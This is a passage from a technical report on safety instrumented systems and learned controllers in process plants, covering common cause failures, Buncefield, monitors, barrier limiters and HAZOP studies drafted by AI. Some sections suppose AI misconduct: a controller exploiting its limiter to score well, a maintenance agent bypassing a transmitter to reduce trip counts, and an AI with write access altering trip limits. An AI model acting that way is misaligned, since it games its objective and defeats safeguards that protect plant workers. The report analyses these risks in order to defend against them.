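Field data suggest that the checklist's range is too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and classified the failures as independent or dependent. It suggests a β of 12 per cent for shutdown valves and 15 per cent for process transmitters, compared with 5 and 6 per cent in an earlier handbook. Its values for all seven equipment groups, which range from 11 to 20 per cent, exceed the checklist's maximum.

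At 12 per cent, the two valves' risk reduction factor falls from 4,100 to about 1,800. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. Their averages are only a rough guide to any single plant, because some installations had no common cause failures in certain equipment groups while others had a great many.

Beta describes channels within the SIS, usually identical ones. It does not give the value of c, which concerns a controller and a SIF that may have little equipment in common. Rausand and Lundteigen describe extending the model to unlike channels by averaging their failure rates, but the result may be unrealistic if the rates are not of the same order of magnitude. Where data exist, engineers can instead enter each shared cause, such as a power failure, a plugged connection or a calibration mistake, as a separate event in a fault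 tree.

The worked example from The 61508 Association applies these corrections to a complete SIF with a redundant logic solver, two shutdown valves and three pressure transmitters, any two of which can trip it. The first calculation gives a risk reduction factor of 777. Raising the transmitters' β from 10 to 15 per cent, as IEC 61508-6 prescribes for a two-out-of-three arrangement, lowers the factor to 717. Allowing for imperfect proof tests lowers it to 295. All three results are in the SIL 2 band, but the last implies more than twice as many accidents as the first.

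In that example the logic solver contributes less than 0.2 per cent of the PFD. Its certified hardware rarely fails undetected, and the calculation does not cover errors in the program. If the owner replaced the trip logic with a neural network on the same hardware, the calculated PFD would not change.

### What a learned controller does to the demand rate

Engineers may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 0.09 per year, for an unqualified controller. A learned controller could meet that figure and still place many more demands on the SIF, because a demand can occur without a control failure.

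Suppose the controller's training rewarded throughput, so it holds the vessel at 11.5 bar instead of 10. Every component works as intended, but disturbances that used to peak at 13 bar now pass the trip limit of 14. If demands on the safety system rise from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, the accident frequency rises from 0.0005 to 0.0025 a year, or once in 400 years. If 5 per cent of those demands had a cause that also disabled the safety system, the frequency would be 0.027 a year, or once in 37 years.

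To get back to 0.0005 with no shared cause, the owner would need a PFD of 0.001, at the edge of SIL 3. More frequent testing could achieve this in principle, but the yearly test would have to be done about every ten weeks. Moving the set point back would probably be cheaper.

IEC 61511 requires owners to compare the actual demand rate with the one they assumed when they set the SIL. This check is slow when demands are rare. If the assumed rate is 0.1 a year but demands actually arrive at random at 0.5 a year, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the first two years. Two demands in that time would be a strong warning, since the chance of two or more at the assumed rate is under 2 per cent.

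Above one demand a year, multiplying the demand rate by the PFD starts to overestimate the accident rate. For the SIF that fails at 10⁻⁶ an hour, or 0.0088 times a year, and is tested yearly, the formula predicts 0.044 accidents a year at ten demands a year. That is five times the SIF's failure rate, which cannot be right because the first demand after a failure exposes it. IEC 61511 therefore notes that the accident rate will not exceed the SIF's dangerous failure rate, and that the hourly, continuous-mode measure is normally appropriate.

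On the hourly scale, 10⁻⁶ per hour falls in SIL 1, although the same SIF with yearly tests reached SIL 2 on the PFD scale. The owner also cannot raise the level by testing more often, because the standard excludes the test interval and the demand rate from SIL determination on the hourly scale.

*Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* derives an average PFD that varies with the demand rate, assuming that each demand also serves as a test. This measure would suit a controller whose demand rate changes after retraining, because a small change in the rate could not by itself cause the SIF to be measured on a different scale.

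### The Buncefield overfill

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the underlying causes, reports that neither of the tank's two separate level instruments worked.

The first was an automatic gauge that displayed the level in the control room. At 03:05 its reading stopped rising although the tank was still filling. Three alarms depended on the same reading, so none of them sounded, and the supervisors relied on alarms to know when to act. An independent high-level switch, set above those alarms, should then have closed the incoming valves and sounded a final alarm, but it did neither. Petrol began to spill at about 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time of the explosion, shortly after 06:00. Over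 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The fire lasted five days.

The instruments worked on different principles and failed in different ways. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, and nobody had found out why. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was a security device and left it off, so after a test the lever could stay in, or drop to, a position that disabled the switch.

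The two failures had organisational causes in common. One contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. Staff did not record the gauge's repeated sticking in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. Nobody on site understood the purpose of the padlock. Management never examined the gauge and the switch together, although the Competent Authority found that the gauge's failings made the site more dependent on the switch, and the switch's frequent unavailability made it more dependent on the gauge.

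A check for shared hardware at Buncefield would probably have found little wrong. Shared maintenance staff and procedures mattered more there than any shared hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen list both among the coupling factors, the common features that expose several items to one cause of failure.

The depot was also running closer to its limits. Throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and pressure on storage space sometimes led supervisors to fill tanks beyond the highest of the three gauge alarms. This left less margin below the switch and created more occasions when it might be needed. The effect was similar to that of the 11.5-bar set point, although no learned controller was involved.

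### Where the formulas mislead

The PFD formula assumes that a test leaves the SIF in working order. At Buncefield, testing could leave the switch disabled, so the chance of failure could jump towards 1 after a test, when the formula puts it at zero.

The formula also leaves out time when people knowingly keep the process running with a SIF out of service. By the first week of April 2004, staff at Buncefield knew that the tank's previous high-level switch did not work, but its replacement did not arrive until 1 July. Three months out of service add 0.25 to the year's average PFD, which puts it outside even the SIL 1 band, however low the switch's failure rate.

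Systematic failures are a deeper problem because they have no steady rate to put into the formula. If someone typed a trip limit as 41 bar instead of 14, the calculated PFD would still be 0.005. Beta helps little here because the method in IEC 61508-6 covers hardware-related common causes.

According to IEC's 2025 draft of that document's third edition, engineers may nevertheless treat the target PFD as achieved if they have met all the standard's requirements. A claimed PFD of 0.005 therefore rests partly on a hardware calculation and partly on a judgement that careful specification, design and review have made the remaining faults rare enough.

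The shared fraction c has a similar weakness, because it depends on the conditions in which the controller fails. Suppose the 5 per cent of control failures that disable the SIF all occur in hard frost, when ice blocks the connections to both pressure transmitters. Engineers retrain the controller on more data from ordinary weather, and its failures fall from 0.1 to 0.02 a year. The frost failures continue at 0.005 a year, so c rises from 5 to 25 per cent and the ceiling on risk reduction drops from 20 to 4. The accident frequency falls by only 7 per cent.

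## Learned controllers in operating plants and the limits placed on their outputs

Learned controllers run parts of some chemical plants, refineries and data centres. In the published cases, the model usually adjusts a few variables on one unit, and the plant keeps its conventional controls, alarms and shutdowns. Most performance figures come from the companies that sell or use the systems. These figures cover energy, throughput and product quality, but not how often the controller placed a demand on a safety function.

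### Chemical and gas plants

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at Yokkaichi in Japan. Operators there used to adjust two valves on one distillation column about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Attempts to automate the job by conventional methods had failed. In January 2022 a learned controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, took over the two valves. Yokogawa (2023) describes the plant's decision to keep the controller as the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant.

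In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, scores the results and adjusts the model towards the actions that scored well. Here the trials took place on a simulator that the engineers built from plant data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, reports that the engineers then reviewed the model's behaviour and that operators entered its recommended settings by hand for six months. After that the model set the valves directly. Yokogawa (2022) says it used a large number of sensors and control valves.

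The controller's first run lasted 35 days, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years. Yokogawa reports that it uses 40 per cent less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The plant's existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active while the model was in use. Fixed rules limit the model's outputs, and operators can stop it and return to conventional control.

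In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators called several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. This weakens the manual fallback, since operators will find it harder to recognise a wrong move if correct ones also surprise them.

Four years is about 35,000 hours. Even with no failures, that is too short to show from experience alone that the controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, the lowest rate engineers may assume for an unqualified BPCS. The record may also cover more than one model. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement reports that the same model stayed in use after plant maintenance, but the later case study describes a new, more stable version that entered service after a shutdown in April 2022.

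At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated models control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The unit absorbs the gases in an amine solution, which it regenerates with steam. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam use and about 5 per cent in power use. Yokogawa trained the models on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions would still apply. Yokogawa does not specify which setpoints or valves the models write to, or how long they had run.

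### Refineries

In refineries, learned controllers mostly send targets to the existing control loops, which move the valves. Imubit, which sells such a controller, says it sends targets minute by minute, within limits that plant engineers set. The conventional loops protect the valves from erratic commands, but they will still hold a bad target accurately.

The refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes an Imubit controller at the Big West refinery in Utah. It runs a debutaniser, a column that separates lighter hydrocarbons from a petrol component. The column was too small for its duty and often flooded, which happens when rising vapour stops the liquid from draining. The controller adjusts two variables, the heat supplied to the bottom of the column and the temperature of the liquid returned to the top. Throughput rose by 2 per cent, according to the company.

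Imubit first trained a neural network on the plant's records to simulate the plant, then trained the controller in hundreds of thousands of simulated runs. A gap in the records can therefore affect both models, and the controller may score well in a simulated upset even though the real column would respond differently. The controller running on site is isolated from the cloud system where development continues, so retraining in the cloud does not change it.

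PTQ reports more than 90 refinery applications, and operators can switch the controllers off. On catalytic crackers, which break heavy oil into lighter products, the targets include the feed rate and the reactor's outlet temperature, according to a later issue of PTQ (2025). Both affect how much heat and gas the unit has to handle, so the plant's fixed limits on them matter more than limits on a product-quality target would.

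### Data-centre cooling

More measurements have been published for data centres, though overheating there mainly threatens equipment and service. Since 2021 a learned controller at one of Meta's data-centre regions has set the target for supply airflow, using temperatures, server load and other sensor readings. The building management system still runs the cooling equipment. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports average savings of 20 per cent in fan energy and 4 per cent in water, with no temperatures out of specification.

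A more detailed test took place in a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on 15 to 20 months of operating records, without a simulator. Every five minutes it read temperatures, humidity and server power, and sent fan speeds and valve openings directly to the cooling units. The operator first allowed it to control four units in each of two server rooms, then six, then all ten or eleven. Any remaining units stayed under conventional control.

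Zhan and colleagues saw no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours during 2024. The ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' fell by 14 to 21 per cent. In the larger room, the cooling units drew about 30 kilowatts instead of 37, while the servers drew about 600. Comparisons within the same week in May showed reductions of 14 to 18 per cent. The largest reductions come from comparing autumn runs with conventional control in May, so part of the difference may be seasonal.

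Zhan and colleagues also tested several controllers on a small rig with 22 servers and a stricter temperature limit. Their own controller stayed within the limit, but two other learned controllers cut energy use by letting the air get too warm. The team had built a penalty for high temperatures into their controller's training score, which makes violations less likely but cannot block a bad command during operation.

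FLUIX AI (2026) announced that its software had controlled cooling at the TenHats data centre in Tennessee for several months, inside limits set by the operators and without breaching service requirements. The reported saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day comes from a model of energy use. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such savings are not always comparable and may not indicate what another site would achieve.

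### Language models in control rooms

Products that use language models mostly advise the operator or wait for approval before acting. Honeywell's Experion Cognition watches for abnormal conditions, explains them and makes changes that the user has approved, according to Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow*. Emerson's agents for power plants can identify why a turbine start-up has stalled and recommend a correction. In Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, a Yokogawa solutions architect describes generative AI as useful for recommendations but "not yet for closed-loop control".

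In a test case in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) assigned a language model to each control loop of a dairy barn's ventilation. The models acted every five minutes through a four-day scenario and wrote a reason for each decision. When two loops conflicted, a fixed rule selected the lower or the higher of their outputs.

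For the example vessel, one loop might propose opening the feed valve to 60 per cent to meet production, and another might propose 20 per cent to limit pressure. The rule would choose 20. Nogueira and Skogestad point out that the rule settles every conflict, whatever the models produce. But it does not check whether either proposal is right, so if the pressure loop wrongly proposed 70 per cent, the valve would open to 60. Nogueira and Skogestad used a small 2024 model that runs on a consumer graphics card, so the trial does not show what the much stronger models of 2026 could do.

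*From Detection to Action* (2026) examines agents that plan a plant's recovery from a fault and validate each action before carrying it out. The organisers of *LLMs and Agents for Process Industries*, a workshop at the IFAC World Congress in August 2026, described results in the field as "intriguing but preliminary".

### Monitors that switch to a conventional backup

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, describes three arrangements that engineers can place between a learned controller and the plant: a conventional backup, a supervisor that restricts outputs, and redundant models with a vote. Designers can use one alone or combine them.

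Google's data-centre cooling system is an early example of a design that combines several limits on a learned controller's outputs. According to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the system discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against the operators' constraints. The local control system then checks each command against its own constraints. Operators can return to the site's ordinary rules at any time. Google also confined the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which reduced the energy savings. The reported saving still averaged about 30 per cent.

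In a backup arrangement, a monitor transfers control of the valve to a conventional controller or shuts the equipment down when it detects a problem. The monitor may examine the model's inputs, outputs or internal state.

An input monitor checks for conditions that the training data did not cover. Checking each reading against its usual range is seldom enough, because 12 bar and very cold feed gas, for example, might each appear often in the vessel's records but never together. An output monitor compares the model's commands with known bounds or with a second model's predictions, so it can also catch errors in familiar conditions. The learned model's confidence is a weaker guide because, as TR 5469 warns, classifiers often produce wrong outputs with high confidence.

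The monitor also has to act early enough for the backup to work. In a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres and a level limit of 5 metres, the level rises 0.3 metres a minute if 0.9 cubic metres a minute flow in and 0.3 flow out. If the inlet valve takes a minute to close at a steady rate, the level climbs another 0.1 metres before it starts to fall. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup by the time the level reaches 4.9 metres, and sooner if its sensor or the backup responds slowly.

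Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, measured how well a monitor caught errors in a simulated car's pedestrian detector. Their rule required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs without any internal warning, and the monitor caught 29 of them. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, though with 100 runs the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent.

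In both missed cases, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover that error. A process monitor has the same weakness. If its specification covers high pressure but not rapid swings of a feed valve, the monitor will allow the swings until they affect the pressure.

### Fixed limits and barrier functions

A supervisor that restricts outputs leaves the learned controller in charge but changes or blocks commands outside a safe range. The simplest version is a fixed limit. If the tank's outflow is a steady 0.3 cubic metres a minute, the highest fixed cap on inflow that is safe at every level up to 5 metres is also 0.3, and under that cap the controller could never raise the level. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can in this way make a learned controller behave like the limiter itself, which removes the benefit of using a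 learned controller.

A control barrier function sets a limit that depends on the state of the process. It starts with a quantity that is positive when the process is safe and zero at the limit. For the tank, this is the remaining margin, b = 5 − h, where h is the level in metres. The limiter then requires:

db/dt ≥ −0.1 × b

The rate constant of 0.1 a minute means that the margin may shrink at no more than 10 per cent of its current size each minute. Since the margin shrinks as fast as the level rises, the level may rise no faster than 0.1 × (5 − h). The level's rate of rise is the net inflow divided by the floor area:

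(inflow − 0.3) / 2 ≤ 0.1 × (5 − h)

At a level of 4.5 metres, the right-hand side is 0.05 metres a minute, so the net inflow may be at most 0.1 cubic metres a minute and the total inflow at most 0.4. The limit on total inflow is 0.5 at 4 metres and 0.32 at 4.9 metres, and at 5 metres it equals the outflow. If the controller always requests more than the limit, the gap between the level and 5 metres halves about every seven minutes but never reaches zero.

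The rate constant determines how early the limiter intervenes. With a constant of 0.05 the limit at 4.5 metres would be 0.35, and with 0.5 it would be 0.8. A high constant restricts the controller less but requires faster valves and more frequent calculation.

The guarantee holds only if the plant can reduce the inflow as the formula requires. TR 5469 also notes that barrier limits are typically conservative and do not steer the process back towards safer conditions. It suggests using them to trigger a conventional stabilising controller where one is available. At the tank, the limiter would then switch to a controller that lowers the level to, say, 4 metres, instead of letting it stay just below 5.

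When no short equation describes a plant, a limiter can simulate each proposed action before allowing it. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) tests this approach with a language model that supervises a simulated distillation column. Before each of the model's proposals takes effect, a gate applies it to a copy of the simulation and checks the outcome against set margins.

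The paper reports two failures of the gate, called "onset invisibility" and "spec-on-bound inadmissibility". The names suggest that the gate could not detect a disturbance as it began, and that it rejected acceptable actions when the required product quality lay exactly on a limit.

If no simulator exists, a second language model could check the proposals. *OperAItor* (2026) considers both simulation and a second model, because an action that the equipment can carry out may still be wrong for the current state of the process. A second model that reads the same alarms and has similar training could easily accept the first model's mistake, so an accurate simulation based on independent physical knowledge is a stronger check.

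### Voting among diverse models

Designers can also run several learned models and combine their outputs, for example by using the median of three proposed valve positions. If one model suddenly commands a fully open valve, its command then has no effect as long as the other two models are right.

Suppose each of the three models is wrong in 1 per cent of cases. If their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong in about 0.03 per cent of cases, a 34-fold improvement. If a tenth of each model's errors came from a cause that affected all three, such as a gap in shared training data, the figure would be about 0.12 per cent, only an eightfold improvement. As with redundant valves, failures from shared causes soon make up most of the total.

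TR 5469 recommends diversity among the models. Different teams can build them from different data, formulate the problem differently, and run them on different hardware with different sensors. It is uncertain how much independence this achieves, and the report leaves open whether the available measures of diversity are suitable for choosing models that will be more robust together. Three models trained on one plant's history will all lack training data on the rare upsets missing from that history, however much their designs differ.

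Voting also takes more resources than a fixed limit and does not guarantee a safe output. If two models output dangerous openings, the middle value is dangerous too. A barrier limit on the combined output would still catch that error, which is one reason to combine it with voting.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) supports combining safety measures. The German research institute worked with Hitachi on a simulated robot arm trained by reinforcement learning to move a workpiece without hitting a person. They added protective, monitoring and checking measures based on TR 5469 and ran 10,000 scenarios. Each measure increased the share of scenarios that ended safely, and using all of them increased it more than any one alone. The measures sometimes intervened when the arm would have finished safely without them, but Fraunhofer IKS judged the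 lost productivity acceptable.

### How limiters fail

A barrier limit is only as good as its measurements and its model of the process. In the following cases the tank starts at 4.5 metres with a true outflow of 0.3, except where stated, and the learned controller always requests more inflow than the limiter allows:

| Condition | Inflow allowed at 4.5 m (m³/min) | What happens to the level |
|---|---|---|
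| Model and sensor correct | 0.40 | Approaches 5 m but does not pass it |
| True outflow only 0.2 because of a partial blockage | 0.40 | Passes 5 m after 7 minutes and approaches 5.5 m |
| Level sensor frozen at 4.5 m | 0.40 | Passes 5 m after 10 minutes and keeps rising |
| Limit recalculated only every 15 minutes | 0.40 | Reaches 5.25 m before the next calculation |
| Limiter assumes no outflow, to be cautious | 0.10 | Falls towards 3.5 m |

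The limiter's formula assumes a value for the outflow, and a blocked outlet makes that value wrong just when the tank most needs protection. The learned controller may have the same error if its training simulator used the same tank equation, in which case it will not compensate. Measuring the outflow would help, but it adds another instrument that can fail.

If the sensor's reading freezes, the limiter repeats the same calculation while the tank fills. A learned controller reading the same sensor will not reduce the inflow either, so the limiter needs its own sensor.

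Designers can guard against blockages by assuming the worst outflow, which is zero. The tank then never overfills in this example, but the plant cannot use the space above 3.5 metres at normal flow. Operators have an incentive to relax or bypass a limiter that removes so much capacity. A better estimate of the outflow, with a smaller allowance for error, would recover some of that capacity.

Another problem can arise if the limiter is active in the training simulator and its interventions do not lower the controller's score, because training then does not discourage them. A controller rewarded for keeping the tank full could learn to command a wide-open inlet constantly and still score very well, while the limiter set the actual inflow. If someone then disabled the limiter at 4.5 metres while the controller was commanding 0.6 cubic metres a minute, the tank would pass its limit in just over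 three minutes. A controller that had learned to hold 4.5 metres without the limiter would be commanding 0.3 cubic metres a minute, and the level would not change.

Engineers can test for this by running the controller in the simulator with the limiter off. They can also penalize each limiter intervention during training and record interventions in the plant. A rising count may mean that the process has changed or that a retrained model is operating closer to its limits.

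### Why an output limiter does not replace the SIS

Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the assurance company DNV, argues in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) for independent monitoring and fixed limits that AI cannot exceed. An output limiter inside the basic process control system (BPCS) provides a fixed limit, but that limit is usually not independent.

Suppose the limiter for the pressure vessel blocks any command to open the feed valve further when the pressure is above 12 bar, and closes the valve at 13 bar. It will stop a learned controller that commands a wide-open valve. It cannot help if the feed valve has stuck open, because it acts through that valve, or if the pressure transmitter it shares with the controller has frozen at 10 bar. The SIF has its own transmitter and shutdown valve, so it can respond in both cases.

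Suppose the BPCS fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, half the time because of a bad command and half because of the valve or transmitter. A limiter that stops 90 per cent of bad commands reduces the demands on the SIF from 0.1 to 0.055 a year. This reduction is useful but less than a factor of two, because the limiter does not prevent valve or transmitter failures.

The cap on credit for basic process control system (BPCS) layers also applies to the limiter on the model's outputs. The limiter might qualify for a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for sequences that begin with a bad command, if it runs separately from the model and has its own transmitter. It would get no credit for sequences that begin with a valve failure.

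To credit the limiter as a SIF, the owner would have to bring it into the SIS and meet IEC 61511 in full:

- The safety requirements must define the hazard, the limit, the safe state and how quickly the function has to reach it.
- The function needs its own sensor and final element, or an analysis that justifies sharing them.
- Its logic needs a suitable logic solver and a program developed for the required SIL, and no fault in the learned controller may be able to change or delay it.
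- The PFD or hourly failure rate must cover the whole chain from sensor to valve, and the plant has to test the function and control every bypass and change.

A barrier limiter that corrects commands every day acts far more than once a year, so its SIL would depend on its hourly failure rate. The assessor would also have to accept the process model inside the barrier formula, including its outflow estimate and assumptions about valve speed.

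A fixed limit that acts only at 14 bar is much easier to justify. It needs no process model, there would normally be less than one demand on it a year, and engineers can test it by applying a known pressure to the transmitter. If it had its own transmitter, logic solver and shutdown valve, it would be the same as the high-pressure trip that the vessel's SIS already provides.

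## How a learned system outside the safety function can still weaken it

The learned controller's valve commands cannot stop the vessel's separate high-pressure trip. A learned system can still make the trip less effective by creating upsets that the trip was not designed to handle, or by influencing the people and tools that set it up and maintain it. Researchers have measured some of these effects, mostly in tests of language models, while the others are supported only by argument.

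### Demands the trip cannot handle

A learned controller that runs the vessel closer to its limits raises the demand rate on the SIF, and accidents become proportionally more frequent. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprint of TR 5469 gives a changed demand rate as its example of usage level C, in which AI affects a safety function from outside.

The controller can also create upsets that the engineers did not foresee. Suppose the shutdown valve is fully closed six seconds after the pressure reaches 14 bar. Under the old controller, the pressure never rose faster than 0.1 bar a second, so it could reach 14.6 bar at most. A learned controller that opens the feed valve abruptly might raise the pressure by 0.4 bar a second, to 16.4 bar, which is above the relief valve's setting of 16 bar. Every part of the SIF would have worked, and its calculated PFD would not change.

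Some upsets may have no SIF. If the controller shut the feed for long periods, the pressure could drop until material flowed back from the outlet pipe, and a trip that responds only to high pressure would not activate.

A restriction plate in the feed line limits the flow no matter how the controller moves the valve. Whenever the controller is replaced or retrained, the review should also check that the safety instrumented function still responds fast enough.

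No demand rates from operating plants have been published, so the evidence here has to come from simulation. *OperAItor* provides an open benchmark that simulates a reactor and distillation column with alarms, spare equipment and safety interlocks. Researchers can use it to see how a language model's interventions affect the process and its protective systems. But the simulation that checks each action uses the same model as the simulated plant, and no real plant matches its model that closely.

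### Shared instruments, power and networks

The separation clauses already restrict shared devices, but a learned controller gives engineers a new reason to share them, because extra inputs often improve its predictions. For example, engineers might feed the controller readings from the SIS's pressure transmitter as well as from its own.

In a conventional controller, anyone can look up which reading the rule uses. A trained network that receives readings from both the control and SIS transmitters combines them, and it may depend almost entirely on the SIS transmitter if that reading was less noisy in the training data. If the SIS transmitter then froze at 10 bar, the controller could overfill the vessel, and the SIF, which relies on the same reading, would not trip. Engineers can look for this dependence by freezing each input in turn in a simulator, and they can remove it by leaving the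 SIS reading out of the network's inputs.

The server that runs the model may also share a power supply with the logic solver. A power loss would close this vessel's spring-operated shutdown valve, but a SIF that has to start a cooling pump would fail along with the controller. The server may request data from the logic solver so often that it overloads the connection.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries, warns that AI can add delays and new paths for attackers, some of them open to the internet. It recommends that plants push data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access to the plant network. These are engineering arguments, and the guidance cites no plant where a learned controller caused such a failure.

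### Write access to the safety system

An AI system that can write to the safety instrumented system (SIS) could raise the trip limit from 14 to 17 bar or leave a bypass in place after a transmitter test. If it had access to the engineering workstation, where engineers edit the safety program, it could also load a different program. The calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD) would not reflect any of these changes.

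A harmless instruction may lead a learned system to weaken a safety function. Suppose a plant asks an AI maintenance agent to reduce the number of false trips. Finding and repairing a noisy transmitter takes days, while bypassing it stops the false trips at once. If the plant judges the agent only by the number of trips, the bypass scores better.

CISA lists the bypassing of safety processes among the main risks of AI in industrial plants. It advises adding points where a person has to intervene when AI updates control logic. That helps only if the person has time to understand each change, and someone who approves dozens a day may miss a dangerous one. A safer design gives the AI system no write access to the SIS and has operators set bypasses with a physical switch and a time limit. The danger from AI is still theoretical, but human intruders reached a plant's safety controllers in 2017.

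### Alarm ranking and operator advice

The alarm at 12 bar protects the vessel only if an operator notices it and acts. Suppose the operator fails to do so one time in ten, so the alarm has a risk reduction factor of 10. The plant then adds a model that ranks alarms by urgency, and in one upset out of ten the model ranks this alarm too low for anyone to see. The chance of no response rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The risk reduction factor falls to about 5, and nearly twice as many of these upsets reach the SIF.

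Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested how five language models judge sensor readings. When one sensor passed its limit, the models' scores were nearly perfect, between 0.975 and 1. When several sensors were high but each was below its limit, none of the models gave an early warning. At the vessel, such a combination could be a pressure of 11.8 bar, a falling outlet flow and an unusually high temperature, which an experienced operator would probably investigate.

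The test covered 60 scenarios. The models included GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer model might do much better. A plant should test the model it intends to use on such combinations, since good results on single limits are weak evidence of how it handles them.

Too many warnings also cause harm. CISA notes that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It advises plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. If a dangerous combination occurs once a year and the model gives one false warning a week, 52 of every 53 warnings are false, and operators would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

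Operators can instead rely on the model too much, so that they miss whatever it misses and lose practice in running the plant by hand. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. It is less certain how strongly language models' advice affects control-room staff. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give to plant operators, leaves alarm fatigue and excessive trust in automation to studies with real operators.

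The plant can limit the damage by keeping every alarm that counts as a protection layer out of the ranking. The 12-bar alarm would have a fixed place on the screen and its own sound, whatever the model recommended. Operators could also practise checking the model's advice against a local pressure gauge.

### Proof-test scheduling

Proof tests take time and sometimes stop production, so operators might want a model to decide which ones can be delayed. But a long enough delay moves the SIF into a lower SIL band.

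CISA gives a fictional example in which a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that the plant might replace equipment too early. For a shutdown valve, the more dangerous error is testing too late, and failures are also harder to predict. A running generator produces vibration and temperature readings all day, but a shutdown valve stands open for months, and its readings may look the same whether it is healthy or stuck.

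The model would therefore have to rely mostly on past tests. Even ten yearly tests without a failure would be weak evidence that a single valve is reliable. With 95 per cent confidence, they rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 a year, while the SIF calculation may assume 0.0088 a year. A model that inferred a low failure rate from the clean record would recommend fewer tests, which would find fewer faults and make the record look even better.

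Efficient scheduling could also introduce common causes of failure. To save labour, the model might schedule one technician to calibrate the controller's transmitter and the SIS transmitter on the same morning with the same test gauge. If the gauge read low, both transmitters would be wrong afterwards.

These problems follow from how hidden failures behave, but nobody has published a measured case of an AI scheduler causing them. A simple safeguard is to treat the test interval in the safety requirements as a maximum, so that the model could bring a test forward but never postpone it. A separate rule could schedule the two transmitters' tests on different days.

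### AI-drafted hazard studies

Engineers choose a plant's SIFs after a hazard study, often a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team goes through the plant drawing section by section and asks what would happen if flow, pressure or another condition departed from its intended value. If the study misses a hazard, the plant may have no SIF for it.

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares worksheets that four language models produced from the same plant drawing with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86 per cent on a measure of textual similarity, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios made sense as hazards. Most of the safeguards the models proposed were procedures, where a plant would usually also need equipment. A reviewer who judged the worksheets by their general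 appearance could easily have overrated them.

That study used models that are now old, including GPT-4o. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) also reports weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out two other kinds of hazard analysis on their own.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, asked nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, to analyse hazards from unintended drive force and assign each an automotive safety integrity level, the road-vehicle counterpart of a SIL. The models were good at identifying who was at risk but poor at rating the risk. The best score was 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common levels equal weight.

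Some of these errors would remove protection. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models rated 14.9 per cent of the hazards that needed an integrity level as needing none. When Wu and colleagues also asked for written reasoning, the figure rose to 41.0 per cent. The rating depends partly on how well a driver could control the car, which the models often misjudged. The numbers do not transfer directly to process plants, but a HAZOP team makes a similar judgement when it decides whether an operator could respond in time.

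In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), an AI agent prepared 52 equipment datasheets for an ammonia plant, a HAZOP with 72 scenarios and 59 safeguards, and a study of the relief valves. No human team had reviewed the HAZOP or the relief study. Every HAZOP entry is labelled "proposed" and lists the agent as its source, which is good practice because it shows a later reviewer which entries nobody has checked. But if the agent has misunderstood the process, its datasheets, HAZOP and relief study may all contain the same mistake.

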